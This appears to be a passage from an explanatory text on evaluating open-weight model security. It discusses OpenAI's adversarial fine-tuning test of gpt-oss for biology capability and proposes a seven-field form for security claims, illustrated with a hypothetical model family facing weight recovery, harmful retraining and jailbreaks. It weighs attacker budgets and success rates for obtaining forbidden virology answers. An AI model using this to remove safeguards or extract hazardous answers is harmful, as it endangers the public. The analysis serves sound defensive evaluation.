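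Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3, a stronger model, to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the others. It generally did better at biology than the other open models, but on most tests at least one of them was already close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

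OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI judged its model by the final harm. Its own researchers removed the safeguards, and the company argued that the model would not be dangerous enough without them, rather than that they would survive. This is probably the most reliable argument for an open release, because no known defence reliably withstands a well-funded attacker. But it works only while the model's abilities are limited. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

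The test may also have underestimated the worst case, because the training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the researchers did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. But they found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model that had seen roughly twice as much biology-related text. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it.

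The comparison with other open models has a different bias. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless even as the models reach a dangerous level of capability.

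### A form for stating a claim

In its test, OpenAI specified most of what a security claim needs, including the attacker's access, budget and threshold. A complete claim has seven fields: goal, access, budget, threshold, utility bound, baseline and success rate.

Suppose a developer trains a base language model, gives it safety training once, and then makes four variants of it with low-rank updates. The developer publishes the variants as the Heron family and keeps the base model private. Its testers report the following results.

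| Field | Exact-weight recovery | Capability restoration | Behavioural jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The base model's weights | A model that answers forbidden virology questions when asked plainly | An answer to a forbidden virology question chosen in advance |
| Access | The weights of all four variants | The same weights, which the attacker may change | The same weights, but the prompt must work on an unaltered variant |
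| Budget | 1,000 GPU-hours | 30 GPU-hours, including failed runs, and 10,000 training examples | 1 GPU-hour and 50 attempts per question |
| Threshold | Total error below 4 | At least 60% on a private test | Two experts judge an answer to be harmful and correct |
| Utility bound | None | At most 10% of general ability lost | None, because the model doesn't change |
| Baseline | 0%. The average of the variants has an error of 38 | 0%. The unaltered variants score at most 31% | 1%. The testers ask the same questions plainly |
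| Success rate | 0 of 30 runs | 1 of 20 searches | 62 of 100 questions |

The three success rates are 0%, 5% and 62%. Their average is about 22%, which doesn't describe the chances of any real attacker.

After 30 failures, the developer can say only that these known methods failed on a single base model within this budget. The base weights may still be unsafe. Even if the runs were independent, an attack that worked 10% of the time would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time.

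The retraining result depends heavily on the compute budget. If the testers allowed 100 GPU-hours instead of 30, 14 of the 20 searches might succeed. Both results would be correct, but a developer who advertised "95% resistance to tampering" without mentioning the 30 GPU-hour limit would mislead people.

In the jailbreak column, the advantage over the baseline is 61 percentage points, so the developer shouldn't claim that Heron resists jailbreaks. The developer could still make a narrower claim about a hosted version with filters, but that claim would need its own column because the attacker would have different access.

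The form also shows which weakness matters most to a particular attacker. Someone with one question would choose a jailbreak, which takes at most one GPU-hour and works more often than not. Someone with 500 questions could spend up to 500 GPU-hours on jailbreaks, or about 100 on a retraining search that would probably produce a model able to answer most of them. Making retraining harder would protect only against the attacker with 500 questions.
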